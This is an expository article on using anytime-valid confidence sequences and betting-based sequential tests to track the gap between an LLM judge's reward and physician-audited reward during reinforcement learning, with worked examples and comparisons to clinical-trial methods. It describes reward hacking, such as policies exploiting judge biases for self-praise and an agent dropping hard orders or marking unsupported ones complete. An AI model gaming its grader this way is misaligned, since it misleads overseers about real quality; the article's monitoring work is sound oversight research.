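# Anytime-valid confidence sequences for the gap between judge reward and human-audited reward

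## Why the gap needs human audits, and why repeated checks mislead

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes responses, a scoring system grades them, and an update makes the high-scoring responses more likely. In mathematics or programming, the score can come from a known answer or a set of tests. Medical advice and creative writing have no answer key, so developers often have a second language model, the judge, score each response against written criteria. The judge is cheap and fast, but it makes mistakes. Training favours whatever the judge rewards, including its mistakes, so judge scores can rise while the people whose opinion the judge is meant to approximate see no improvement. An anytime-valid confidence sequence is a statistical tool for tracking the gap between judge and human scores from a small number of human scores, and its error rate holds no matter how often the trainer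 checks it.

### The running case

Suppose a developer trains a model to answer medical questions over 400 iterations. In each iteration, the policy (the model in its current version) answers several hundred prompts, the judge scores every answer from 0 to 1, and the developer then updates the policy. After each iteration, the developer sends ten of the answers, chosen at random, to physicians, who score them on the same scale.

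The numbers are invented, but the set-up is close to real practice. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model on about 12,500 medical prompts with a judge reward between 0 and 1. Every 25 iterations, they compared the judge with a stronger reference, which was a panel of three frontier models rather than physicians. Nobody uses the better grader for everything because it costs too much. The stronger model that Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used for periodic checks in *Rubric Dropout* cost twenty times as much as their training judge, and physicians presumably cost much more than either.

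Write J for the judge reward of a response and H for its human-audited reward. The gap for that response is D = J - H. If the judge gives an answer 0.80 and the physician gives it 0.65, D is 0.15. For the run as a whole the relevant quantity is the mean,

Δ_t = E_t[D] = E_t[J] - E_t[H],

where E_t averages over all the responses the policy would produce at iteration t, audited or not. Before the run the developer fixes a tolerance ε, here 0.10, and plans to halt training if the gap exceeds it. A false halt is a stop although the gap never exceeded the tolerance in the sense the test specifies. The last clause matters, because "the gap" might mean the gap at one iteration or an average over many, and a test controls false halts only for the version in its own hypothesis.

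Ten audits give little information on their own. If D has a standard deviation of 0.3, the average of ten values has a standard error of about 0.095, nearly as large as the tolerance. After 40 iterations the developer has 400 audits, and the standard error of their average falls to 0.015. So the developer has to pool audits across iterations, and will naturally check the results as the pool grows.

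### A widening gap and a falling score

A positive gap can come from a judge that has scored too high from the start. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, model the judge's score as the sum of the true reward, a bias that depends on the response, and noise. Noise with mean zero averages out. If the bias is the same for every response, Δ_t stays flat and the policy has nothing to exploit. Common training algorithms compare each response only with others to the same prompt, so a bonus that every response receives cancels. Yang and colleagues rely on this when they interpret their curves, because a fixed bias shifts a curve by a constant and cannot make the reference score fall while the judge's score rises.

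Even a constant bias in the judge counts toward the tolerance ε. If the judge overrates everything by 0.08 and ε is 0.10, the gap only has to grow by 0.02 to reach the limit. A developer who cares only about growth should audit the starting policy to measure its gap, then either set ε above that baseline or test the change from it.

The gap grows when the policy moves towards responses that the judge overrates more than average, but human-audited reward may still be rising. Since H = J - D, mean human-audited reward falls exactly when the gap grows faster than judge reward. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive the same condition for a grader that only accepts or rejects (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards). Suppose the grader accepts a response with probability p, and a share q of accepted responses are wrong. If it never rejects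 a correct response, correctness is p(1 - q) and the gap is pq. If p then rises from 0.50 to 0.80 while q rises from 0.10 to 0.25, the gap quadruples from 0.05 to 0.20, but correctness also improves, from 0.45 to 0.60. In one of their simulations, which started with q at 0.3, correctness first improved and then declined, while q grew throughout.

The best-known formal definition of reward hacking depends on whether the true reward falls, not on the size of the gap. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a pair of reward functions hackable if there are two policies where switching from one to the other raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. The table compares that criterion with a tolerance of 0.10, using invented start and end values for four runs.

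| Run | Judge reward | Human-audited reward | Gap | Gap ends above 0.10? | Start and end ranked in opposite orders? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant bias | 0.50 to 0.70 | 0.42 to 0.62 | 0.08 to 0.08 | No | No |
| Gap grows, quality rises | 0.50 to 0.80 | 0.45 to 0.60 | 0.05 to 0.20 | Yes | No |
| Gap grows, quality falls | 0.50 to 0.80 | 0.45 to 0.40 | 0.05 to 0.40 | Yes | Yes |
| Small reversal | 0.70 to 0.72 | 0.68 to 0.66 | 0.02 to 0.06 | No | Yes |

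Neither criterion implies the other. A halt on the gap means that the judge now overrates the policy by more than the agreed amount and its reward has become a poor guide, but not necessarily that answers have got worse. A developer who wants to stop when quality declines needs a separate test on H.

Skalse and colleagues show that when all stochastic policies are allowed, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank every policy the same way or one of them is constant. No realistic judge will match human scores that closely, so almost any judge is hackable in principle. This is a reason to measure how much hacking has occurred in a given run rather than try to prove the judge safe in advance.

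The gap also differs from exploitation, which is judge reward gained through the judge's errors without the quality humans would credit. In *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026), an agent processes orders and is scored on the fraction of orders in its submitted list that are marked "complete". It can raise the score by dropping hard orders from the list or marking orders complete without support, but it can also enter wrong quantities in good faith. The paper scripts three episodes with the same score, true progress and gap, one of which is an honest failure. A counterfactual test distinguishes them by restoring the dropped orders or clearing the unsupported marks and checking whether the score falls. Δ_t therefore measures how much judge reward exceeds human-audited reward, whatever the cause, and a trainer who has halted training still has to read the audited responses to find the cause.

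### Why the training record cannot replace audits

Moya and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no monitor can determine the gap from a training run's log. Such a monitor would be convenient because physicians are expensive and a run already produces an enormous log.

They take a fixed verifier R that accepts (1) or rejects (0) each response y to a prompt x, and an unknown rule c that marks each response correct (1) or incorrect (0). They assume no false negatives, so c(x, y) ≤ R(x, y) and the verifier's only possible error is accepting an incorrect response. The record L_t holds everything the run generates up to time t, including prompts, responses, verdicts, policy parameters, probabilities and gradients. It contains no information about correctness beyond the verdicts.

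Proposition 4.1 states that L_t has the same probability distribution in two possible worlds. In the first, c = R, so every accepted response is correct and the gap is zero. In the second, correctness follows a rule c₁ that agrees with the verifier on every rejected response but counts as wrong some responses that the policy produces and the verifier accepts, so the gap is positive.

The proof is an induction over training steps. Start both runs from the same policy and give them the same random draws. If the two records agree up to step n, both runs pick the same prompt and sample the same response. The verifier returns the same verdict, because it depends on the response and not on c. The update is then the same, and the records agree at step n + 1. A monitor is a function of the record, possibly with some randomness of its own, so its chance of raising an alarm is the same in both worlds:

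Pr(alarm | c₁) = Pr(alarm | c = R).

The left side is the detection rate and the right side is the false-alarm rate. If the monitor is tuned to raise an alarm in 5% of clean runs, it will also raise one in 5% of corrupted runs. A longer log does not help, because the same induction covers the added entries. In the language-model experiment by Moya and colleagues, ordinary training ended with the verifier accepting 99.4% of test responses, although very few were correct. If all of them had been correct, the same verdicts would have produced the same log.

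Dropping the assumption of no false negatives does not make the monitor work, because the larger set of possible correctness rules still contains the two indistinguishable ones. The restriction to yes-or-no verdicts also seems harmless, since the induction uses only the fact that the human score never enters the loop, which is equally true of a judge that gives 0.80. The assumption of a fixed verifier matters more. If the developers revise the judge halfway through because physicians complained, information about H has entered the record, and the argument no longer applies as it stands.

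Proposition 4.1 rules out a guarantee over all correctness rules that fit the verdicts, but some monitors still do well on some tasks. Wang and colleagues planted known biases in a judge, such as a bonus for answers that contain self-praise, and gave a language-model agent the prompts, responses, rubrics and visible scores. The best version of the agent located the start of the hacking in all six test runs, on average 20 steps from the reference point. Two simpler monitors that inspected reasoning one step at a time missed three of the six. Mahmoud and colleagues report that a signal computed from the policy's own log-probabilities closely tracked their reference reward. These results are consistent with the proposition. The agent has outside knowledge, for instance that self-praise does not make an answer better, which excludes some of the candidate rules. But its reliability depends on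 whether it recognizes the shortcut, and a monitor that shares the judge's blind spots will miss the same errors. These tools seem useful as early warnings, but a developer could not state their error rate beforehand.

An audit adds human scores, which the log lacks. Each score eliminates every correctness rule inconsistent with it, and a random sample of scores also provides information about the unaudited responses. Estimates from a sample have sampling error, so statistical testing is needed.

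### What goes wrong when the trainer keeps looking

A test starts with a null hypothesis, a claim that is kept unless there is strong evidence against it. Here the null hypothesis is that the mean gap is at most ε. Rejecting a true null hypothesis is a false alarm, which becomes a false halt if the developer halts on rejection. An ordinary 5% test limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% for one analysis at a sample size chosen in advance. Likewise, an ordinary 95% confidence interval contains the true value with probability 95% if it is computed once, at a sample size chosen in advance.

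Suppose the developer runs such a test after iteration 40, with 400 audits and a standard error of 0.015. The test rejects if the average audited gap exceeds 0.10 + 1.645 × 0.015, or about 0.125. This would be fine for a single planned test, but the developer has already run the same test after each of the 39 earlier iterations and would have halted if any of those tests had rejected.

Medical statisticians met this problem decades ago, in trials where investigators inspect results every few months. Gluud and Thorlund (2025), in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis of trial data*, trace the calculations to work by Peter Armitage and Klim McPherson from 1969 onwards. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, tabulated the consequences of repeated checks when two treatments work equally well. The table assumes normally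 distributed outcomes with known variance and a two-sided 5% test at equally spaced looks.

| Looks at the data | Chance of at least one false alarm at 5% per look | Level per look that keeps the total at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 2.94% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.58% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.06% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.75% |
| 100 | 37% | not tabulated |
| 1,000 | 53% | not tabulated |
| No limit | 100% | no fixed level works |

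Five looks nearly triple the error rate, and ten nearly quadruple it. Ten independent tests would raise it further, to about 40%, but successive looks share most of their data, so their results tend to agree. The last row is the most worrying, because a running average, measured in standard errors, keeps fluctuating and eventually crosses any fixed threshold. By Pocock's figures, the running example, with 400 looks, has an error rate between 37% and 53%. A one-sided test on the gap has somewhat different error rates but the same problem, which is worst when the true gap equals the tolerance.

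Pocock's remedy, shown in the right-hand column, is to use a stricter significance level at each look. This works only if the number of looks is fixed in advance, which is rarely the case in training runs. The developer may extend the run from 400 iterations to 600 because judge reward is still climbing, order extra audits after a week of worrying results, or stop early when the compute budget runs short. Statisticians call this optional stopping, meaning that the data collected so far influence when collection ends. In *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2023) trace criticism of it to the 1940s, when William Feller noticed it in research on extrasensory perception. The practice has persisted despite the criticism. They cite a survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted deciding whether to collect more data after checking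 whether the results were significant. They propose giving researchers methods that allow such checks.

An ordinary interval has at least a 1 - α chance of covering the true value at each planned sample size taken alone. For a confidence sequence, as Ramdas and colleagues define it, the chance that all the intervals cover their target, at every time from the first audit onwards, is at least 1 - α. Similarly, if the null hypothesis is true, the chance that a sequential test ever rejects it is at most α. Statisticians usually build both from e-processes, which are running measures of evidence that remain valid at any stopping time.

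With α set at 5%, the developer therefore has at most a 5% chance of a false halt over the whole run if the gap stays within tolerance. She can check after every iteration or every audit, and extend the run or stop it early, without deciding any of this in advance. The guarantee covers only false halts. If the gap is too large, the time until the alarm depends on the size of the excess and the number of audits, and the protection against repeated checks usually delays the alarm somewhat.

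## Turning audited gaps into a confidence sequence and a halting rule

The developer can build a test with this guarantee by treating each audit as a small bet against the claim that the gap is within tolerance, starting with one unit of imaginary money. If the claim is true, no betting strategy makes money on average, so a large profit is evidence that the claim is false.

Suppose for now that she freezes the policy and gives every response the same chance of an audit. The audited gaps D_1, D_2 and so on are then independent draws with the same mean Δ, and the null hypothesis is Δ ≤ ε. Training updates and uneven sampling each require changes to the method.

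### One bet per audit

After n audits, her wealth is

W_n = [1 + λ_1(D_1 - ε)] × [1 + λ_2(D_2 - ε)] × ... × [1 + λ_n(D_n - ε)],

with W_0 = 1. The number λ_i is the size of her bet on audit i. Her wealth rises when the judge overrates a response by more than ε and falls when D_i is below ε. She may base λ_i on everything she saw in earlier audits, but she has to fix it before she sees D_i. Statisticians call such a choice predictable. If she reads a physician's score and then excludes that audit as unrepresentative, she has in effect set λ_i to zero after the fact, and the guarantee no longer holds.

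Each bet must lie between 0 and 1/(1 + ε). Both scores lie between 0 and 1, so D_i is at least -1 and D_i - ε is at least -(1 + ε). The bet times D_i - ε is therefore at least -1, so no factor is negative. If the developer bets the maximum, she can lose all her wealth on one audit, but it cannot fall below zero.

If the null hypothesis is true, each factor also has a mean of at most 1, given the earlier audits. At that point λ_i is a known number, so the mean of the factor is

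1 + λ_i(Δ - ε),

and Δ - ε is zero or negative. Her expected wealth after the next audit is therefore never more than her present wealth, and E[W_n] ≤ 1 for every n. A process that starts at 1, never becomes negative and never rises on average is a test supermartingale, the simplest kind of e-process. If the average stays exactly constant, it is a test martingale.

This argument needs only the bounds on the scores and the mean of D. It doesn't assume that D is normally distributed or that its variance is known, which helps when most audits show near agreement and a few show large errors. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2022) proves that every test martingale for the mean of bounded observations has this product form, for some predictable sequence of bets.

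### Why the threshold is 1/α

At any single audit n, a nonnegative quantity with mean at most 1 can reach 20 with probability at most 1/20. Otherwise those cases alone would push the mean above 1. This is Markov's inequality, and it covers only one look. Ville's inequality gives the same bound for all looks together:

Pr(W_n ≥ 1/α for some n) ≤ α, if Δ ≤ ε.

To prove it, suppose the developer stops betting as soon as her wealth reaches 1/α, by setting every later λ_i to zero. The rules allow this, because she knows before each audit whether her wealth has reached the threshold. Call her wealth under this plan V_n. It is still a product of permitted factors, so E[V_N] ≤ 1 for any number of audits N. If W_n reached 1/α at or before audit N, then V_N is at least 1/α, and otherwise V_N is at least zero. Hence

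1 ≥ E[V_N] ≥ (1/α) × Pr(W_n reaches 1/α by audit N),

and the probability is at most α. The bound does not depend on N, so it still holds as N grows without limit.

The halting rule is therefore to stop when W_n reaches 1/α, which is 20 for an error level of 5%, regardless of how many audits have been done. If wealth crosses this threshold and later falls back, the rejection stands. The developer has to fix α before the run. If she sees her wealth peak at 12 and then chooses an error level of 1/12, the test is no longer valid.

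Jean Ville published his inequality in 1939, and Abraham Wald developed sequential tests from likelihood ratios in the 1940s. Donald Darling and Herbert Robbins introduced confidence sequences in 1967. According to Ramdas and colleagues, these methods remained a niche topic until about 2017. Howard and colleagues then extended them to many kinds of non-normal data, and Waudby-Smith and Ramdas developed the betting version for bounded means.

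### An example that takes about 71 audits

Suppose the judge and the physician each pass or fail an answer, so D is 1, 0 or -1. The tolerance is 0.05, the error level is 5%, and the developer always bets λ = 0.5. The invented probabilities below give a true gap of 0.25 - 0.05 = 0.20, well above the tolerance.

| Audit result | D | Probability | Factor | Natural log of factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
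| Judge passes, physician fails | 1 | 0.25 | 1.475 | 0.389 |
| Both agree | 0 | 0.70 | 0.975 | -0.025 |
| Judge fails, physician passes | -1 | 0.05 | 0.475 | -0.744 |

Each audit multiplies wealth by a factor, so the useful average is the mean logarithm of that factor. Weighting the last column by the probabilities gives log growth of about 0.042 per audit. The threshold of 20 has a logarithm of 3.00, so the developer needs roughly 71 audits (3.00/0.042). A few very lucky runs inflate the plain average of the factors, 1.075, which would give an estimate of only 41 audits.

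The halting time varies a great deal. Eight false passes in a row would trigger a halt after eight audits, while a few false fails early on can delay the halt by dozens of audits. *Bayes, E-values, and Testing* (Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi, 2026) gives a formula for the spread, which puts the standard deviation here at about 50 audits. The paper also simulates a similar problem, testing a coin that lands heads 65% of the time against a fair one, with the same threshold of 20. Dividing the log of the threshold by the expected growth in log-wealth per toss predicted 65.6 tosses. The simulated average was 68.2, with a standard deviation of 53. The average slightly exceeds the prediction because wealth usually jumps past the threshold instead of landing on it. In the audit example, the last jump adds at most 0.389 to log-wealth, so the true average lies between 71 and about 80 audits.

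If the gap were exactly at the tolerance, say with probabilities of 0.10, 0.85 and 0.05, the average factor would be 1 but its average logarithm would be -0.02. Typical wealth would then shrink by about 2% per audit. A few runs would still grow by luck, but by Ville's inequality, at most 5% of all runs would ever reach a wealth of 20.

### Choosing the size of the bets

Any predictable bets within the limits control false halts. A bad choice only delays halting, but the delay can be long, as the same example shows for other constant bets.

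| Bet λ | Growth in log-wealth per audit | Approximate audits to a halt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.014 | 220 |
| 0.25 | 0.029 | 102 |
| 0.50 | 0.042 | 71 |
| 0.54 | 0.043 | 70 |
| 0.80 | 0.021 | 142 |
| 0.90 | -0.023 | wealth shrinks |

Small bets make wealth grow more slowly than the evidence allows. Very large bets lose so much on each false fail that wealth falls in the long run, even though the gap is four times the tolerance. The best constant bet maximizes the expected logarithm of the factor by which each audit multiplies wealth, a rule John Kelly proposed for gambling in 1956.

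The best bet depends on the gap the developer is trying to measure. If the probabilities were 0.15, 0.80 and 0.05, the gap would be 0.10, still twice the tolerance. The developer would then need more than 3,500 audits with a bet of 0.5, but about 450 with a bet of 0.27. Sokolova and Sokolov (2026), in *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*, found the same sensitivity in simulated trials with at most 200 pairs of patients. The test detected a real treatment effect in 72% of trials with the best bet (0.31), 59% with a bet of 0.50, and 12% with a bet of 0.10.

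In practice the developer can estimate the best bet as she goes. A common approximation, which Ramdas, in *Game-theoretic statistics & sequential anytime-valid inference (SAVI)*, gives in a tutorial, becomes here

λ_i = (m̂ - ε) / (ŝ² + (m̂ - ε)²),

where m̂ and ŝ² are the mean and variance of the gaps audited before audit i. With the true values from the example, a mean of 0.20 and a variance of 0.26, it gives 0.53, close to the optimum of 0.54. Early estimates are noisy, so it is sensible to cap the bet at half or three-quarters of the permitted maximum, and to bet nothing while m̂ is below ε.

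Waudby-Smith and Ramdas also recommend a plug-in rule that does not use the estimated excess over ε. For scores rescaled to [0, 1], the bet on observation t is the square root of 2 log(2/α) / (ŝ² t log(t + 1)), again with a cap. The bets are larger when the data vary little, and they shrink over time. This rule suits a developer who cares more about narrow intervals throughout the run than about the fastest alarm at one gap.

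A third approach is to divide the starting money among many constant bets instead of choosing one, let each account grow or shrink separately, and add up the total. The accounts with good bets soon hold most of the money. *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) uses a version whose log-wealth after n audits is never more than log n + 2 below that of the best constant bet. At a few hundred audits, that possible shortfall is large compared with the 3.00 needed for a halt. In the 71-audit example, the bound by itself would guarantee a halt only after about 250 audits on a typical run. But the bound describes the worst case, and a mixture concentrated on plausible bets will usually do better.

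She cannot run several strategies and report whichever earned most. Polson and colleagues show why with two gamblers who each start with 1 unit and bet it all on a fair coin toss, one on heads and the other on tails. After the toss, the richer gambler always has 2 units, but their average wealth is exactly 1. She can instead average the wealth of any set of valid strategies, which preserves the guarantee if she fixes the weights in advance.

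### From one test to a confidence sequence

Wealth shows how strong the evidence is against a gap within tolerance, but not how large the gap might be. To find that out, the developer can run the same game against every candidate value m between -1 and 1, using the same audits. In each game she puts half her money on the gap being larger than m and half on its being smaller:

W_n(m) = ½ × product of [1 + λ_i(D_i - m)] + ½ × product of [1 - λ_i(D_i - m)].

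The bets may differ between the two products and between candidates, provided they are predictable and no factor can become negative. She rejects a candidate as soon as its wealth reaches 1/α. The candidates that remain after n audits form the confidence set C_n, and these sets together are a confidence sequence.

With probability at least 1 − α, the confidence sequence contains the true gap Δ at every n. It misses Δ only if the developer rejects the candidate Δ, which requires W_n(Δ) to reach 1/α at some n. When the candidate is the true gap, both products are test martingales, so W_n(Δ) is one too, and Ville's inequality bounds the probability that it ever reaches 1/α by α. Every other candidate is false, so rejecting it is not an error, and the developer can test infinitely many candidates at once without correcting for their number.

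For some betting rules, the surviving candidates might not form a single interval. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas avoid this by replacing the sum of the two halves with the larger half, and by deriving all the bets from one common sequence that does not depend on m. The first product then falls as m rises and the second grows, so the surviving candidates always form an interval. Using the larger half is safe because it never exceeds the sum. The interval has no simple formula, but computing the products on a grid of a thousand candidates takes negligible compute compared with a training step.

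### How wide the intervals are

Older constructions replace the factors with exponential terms that are easier to handle. The best known of them comes from Hoeffding's inequality. For one planned look at n audits it gives an interval with a half-width of

√(2 log(2/α)/n)

on the scale of D. This treats the data as if they had the largest standard deviation possible for values between -1 and 1, which is 1. Bernstein's inequality multiplies the leading term by the actual standard deviation but requires the developer to know it. Empirical Bernstein methods estimate it from the audits.

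The table applies these constructions to the running case, with 400 audits and a standard deviation of 0.3. The half-widths are approximate values at 95% confidence, calculated from the formulas of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas assuming the estimated variance is accurate.

| Construction | One planned look | Valid at every look |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.05 | 0.06 |
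| Betting | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Ordinary interval from the normal curve | 0.03 | not valid |

The choice of construction matters more here than requiring the sequence to be valid at every look. If the average audited gap were 0.17 and the tolerance 0.10, the betting sequence would have a lower limit near 0.12, which would justify a halt. The Hoeffding sequence's lower limit would be about zero, too low to justify halting.

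Betting intervals tend to be narrower because they use more of the allowed error level. At the true mean, the betting product stays at exactly 1 on average, whereas the exponential versions decline on average and so reach 1/α less often than the error level allows. The difference is largest for skewed data with low variance. In Waudby-Smith and Ramdas's simulations, all three constructions give similar widths for data that resemble fair coin tosses.

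Shekhar and Ramdas proved that the betting interval for a fixed sample size is asymptotically at least as narrow as Bernstein's, even though it doesn't require knowing the variance. To find how much narrower an interval could be, they derived a lower bound on the width of any valid interval. The bound depends on how close the true distribution is to distributions with other means, measured by relative entropy, which is the average log-likelihood ratio per observation under the true distribution. For any given alternative mean, the smallest relative entropy equals the highest rate at which a bettor's wealth can grow when betting against that mean, so betting well is equivalent to distinguishing the two means as fast as possible.

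The betting interval matches their lower limit up to a factor of two and a term of order log n. They proved a similar result for confidence sequences, comparing them by the expected number of observations needed to reach a given width. With a few hundred audits, neither the factor nor the log n term is negligible, so the evidence for betting at that scale comes mostly from simulations.

In the 71-audit example, the same reasoning shows that a test must average at least about 70 audits if it keeps false halts below 5% for every distribution within tolerance and is certain to halt eventually at the true distribution. The accumulated relative entropy when such a test halts must average at least log 20, and the closest distribution within tolerance contributes only 0.0425 per audit. The simple bet of 0.5 averages between 71 and 80 audits, so the developer can gain little more without accepting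 a test that sometimes never halts.

### Halting, continuing, or neither

If the interval's lower limit is above ε, that is a reason to halt. If its upper limit is below ε, that is evidence that the judge is still accurate enough for the frozen policy. When ε lies inside the interval, the audits support neither conclusion.

A developer can easily mistake the absence of an alarm for evidence that the judge is harmless. In the example with a gap of 0.10, twice the tolerance, a developer who bet 0.5 would probably see no alarm for hundreds of audits. Her wealth alone would not distinguish this judge from a harmless one, but an interval from 0.02 to 0.18 would show her that the gap could still be above or below the tolerance of 0.05.

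To gather evidence for continuing, she can bet in the other direction, with factors 1 + λ_i(ε - D_i) and bets between 0 and 1/(1 - ε). This tests the hypothesis that the gap is at least ε, and wealth of 1/α is evidence that it is smaller. Showing that the gap is below the tolerance can take more audits than showing that it is above. Suppose the judge is unbiased, and D equals 1, 0 and -1 with probabilities 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05. With bets of 0.5, she would need about 270 audits to show that the gap is below 0.05, compared with 71 to detect a gap of 0.20. The difference arises because the unbiased judge's gap is only 0.05 from the tolerance, while a gap of 0.20 is 0.15 from it.

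Sokolova and Sokolov studied the corresponding problem in medicine, ending a trial because the treatment is too weak to matter. In their simulations, the true benefit was 3 percentage points, and only a benefit of 10 or more counted as worthwhile. With up to 300 pairs of patients, the upper limit of a 95% confidence sequence ruled out a worthwhile benefit in 14% of trials, while a dedicated test in the reverse direction did so in 54%. Part of the difference comes from the dedicated test's looser error level of 10%. Still, a developer who wants reassurance should plan a separate test with its own error level.

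Using both ends of one interval also delays the halt. In a two-sided 95% sequence, only half the starting wealth is bet on a large gap, so that half has to grow by a factor of 40 instead of 20. In the 71-audit example, this moves the expected halt to about 87 audits.

### The cost in power

A serious objection from statisticians is that, at a fixed number of observations, anytime-valid tests usually have less power (the probability of detecting a real problem) than fixed-sample tests. *Anytime Validity is Free* (Koning and van Meer, 2025) gives an example with 100 normally distributed observations, and *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (Holmes and Walker, 2026) reports one with about 500. Sokolova and Sokolov compared betting with group-sequential designs, which include Pocock's stricter levels.

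| Comparison | Power of the planned test | Power of the betting or likelihood-ratio test |
|---|---|---|
| Koning and van Meer, one look at 100 observations | 91% | 79% if it uses the true effect, 47% if it learns the effect |
| Holmes and Walker, one look at about 500 observations | 90% | 44% |
| Sokolova and Sokolov, 5 looks at up to 200 pairs | 87% | 69% |
| Sokolova and Sokolov, 20 looks at up to 200 pairs | 86% | 72% |

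These losses all assume a deadline. A betting test reserves some of its permitted errors for data that may arrive later, and those go unused if the study ends at 200 pairs. In the simulation with 20 looks, the betting test raised false alarms in only 1.2% of trials, below its target of 2.5%. The loss also depends on the effect size. In other settings that Sokolova and Sokolov tried, the group-sequential design led by 55% to 26% for a small effect but only by 99.9% to 97.8% for a large one.

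**A single planned test** is the best choice when there will be only one decision, such as whether to release a finished model after 100 audits. In the 71-audit example, an ordinary one-sided test planned for 71 audits would detect the gap about 80% of the time. By a rough calculation, the betting test would have halted by then in about 60% of runs. But the planned test cannot stop early, or continue if the result narrowly misses significance.

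It also depends heavily on the gap the developer plans for. If the smallest gap she wants to detect is 0.10, a planned test with 80% power needs about 470 audits. If the gap is actually 0.20, she would still need all 470, while a betting test tuned to 0.10 would halt after about 97 on average. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) reports the same pattern. A fixed test planned for 2,676 observations always used all of them, while the sequential test used fewer on average, and the reduction was largest when the true effect was larger than planned.

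**Bonferroni's correction** divides the error level among the planned checkpoints, so ten checks at a total of 5% use 0.5% each. It doesn't require knowing how the checks are related, and they can even use different statistics. It is a reasonable choice for three or four checks, but with more it becomes stricter than necessary because it ignores the overlap between successive checks. For ten checks, Pocock's level per check is about twice as high. With 400 checks, Bonferroni would require an average gap 3.7 standard errors above the tolerance each time. A constant bet needs an excess of about 2.4 standard errors at the sample size that suits it best, and about 3.1 at a quarter or four times that size.

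**Group-sequential designs** suit a developer who knows how many audits she will buy and roughly when she will look at the results. The timing of the looks can vary if she uses an alpha-spending function, which sets how much of the error level the test may use by each stage. According to *A General Framework for Optimal Group Sequential Testing via Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* (2026), these designs remain the default in clinical trials and at large technology firms. For a run of fixed length with an audit batch every 50 iterations, they would probably detect an excessive gap more often than betting would. But they usually rely on a normal approximation, which may be poor at an early look with 20 audits, most of which show no disagreement.

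Koning and van Meer argue that even the loss of power at a deadline is avoidable. Their method starts with any valid test planned for N observations. After each observation, it computes the probability that this test will eventually reject, given the data so far and assuming that the null hypothesis is true. The resulting sequence is anytime-valid and matches the original test at observation N, so it has the same power there. Before N, however, it usually gives a number between 0 and 1 rather than a decision. In their illustration, it passed 0.999 after 77 of 100 observations without reaching 1.

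Holmes and Walker use that number in a stopping rule: they reject the null hypothesis once it passes a threshold set by simulation, and they run the underlying test at a slightly stricter level to compensate. In their example, this gave 91% power with a maximum sample only 2% larger than the original, and it typically stopped about a quarter earlier when the effect was real.

Both methods undermine the general claim that anytime validity must reduce power. Unlike betting, though, they require a developer auditing a judge to set a maximum number of audits and to know or simulate how the data behave when the null hypothesis is true. The null hypothesis that the mean gap is at most ε includes every distribution between -1 and 1 with such a mean. For a null this broad, Koning and van Meer compute the probability under every distribution it contains and take the smallest. With several hundred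 audits, a normal approximation may be enough, but the guarantee is then only approximate.

The developer can extend the run beyond the planned maximum, provided she decides to do so before the planned test ends. Koning and van Meer show that if the current value is 0.30 when she decides, she can test the new audits at a level of 30% and still keep the original overall guarantee. Once the test has ended without a rejection, the value is 0, so she has no level left at which to test new audits.

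Betting is therefore most useful when the length of the run is open, the audits arrive irregularly, or someone will look at every batch regardless of the protocol. A developer who expects to depart from a planned schedule can also run a group-sequential test and a betting test side by side. If she will halt when either rejects, she has to split the error level between them. With 4% for the group-sequential test and 1% for the betting test, her wealth would have to reach 100, which takes about 109 audits in the 71-audit example.

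## When the policy changes at every iteration

A frozen policy has a single gap, but training replaces the policy after every iteration. A run of 400 iterations therefore has 400 gaps, Δ_1 to Δ_400, and the developer audits each policy only ten times. Before she can test whether "the gap" is within tolerance, she has to decide which summary of these gaps to test. Δ̄_t denotes the running average (Δ_1 + ... + Δ_t)/t, and Δ_0 denotes the gap of the policy before training.

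| Null hypothesis | Condition, for every t | What a rejection means |
|---|---|---|
| Every-iteration null | Δ_t ≤ ε | At least one policy had a gap above ε |
| Running-average null | Δ̄_t ≤ ε | The average gap since the start exceeded ε at some point |
| Baseline null | Δ̄_t ≤ Δ_0 + ε | The average gap rose more than ε above the starting policy's gap |

If every gap is within tolerance, so is every running average. A test that controls false halts under the running-average null therefore also controls them under the every-iteration null. The reverse is not true, because the developer can bet more freely when testing the every-iteration null.

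### Testing whether every gap is within tolerance

The betting product needs no change here. When the developer places bet λ_i, the current policy already exists and its gap Δ_t is a fixed number, although she doesn't know it. Given everything that happened before, the next factor has mean 1 + λ_i(Δ_t - ε), which is at most 1 if Δ_t ≤ ε, and this is the only property the earlier proof used.

The audits may influence training. Suppose the physicians' scores after iteration 40 worry the developer, and she lowers the learning rate or adds the audited answers to the training data. Either change affects Δ_41, but it happens before she draws any audit from policy 41. Choe and Ramdas (2023), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, make the same point with a game in which two forecasters predict a series of events. Their methods remain valid even if the process that generates the events reacts to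 everything that has happened so far, including the forecasts.

The confidence sequence loses more of its guarantee than the test does. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas let the variance and shape of the distribution change from one observation to the next, but their intervals require a constant conditional mean. If the gap drifts and the same bets apply to every candidate value, the lower limit is still a valid lower bound on the largest gap so far, and the upper limit is still a valid upper bound on the smallest. The two limits no longer bound the same quantity, and after a large change they may exclude every candidate value.

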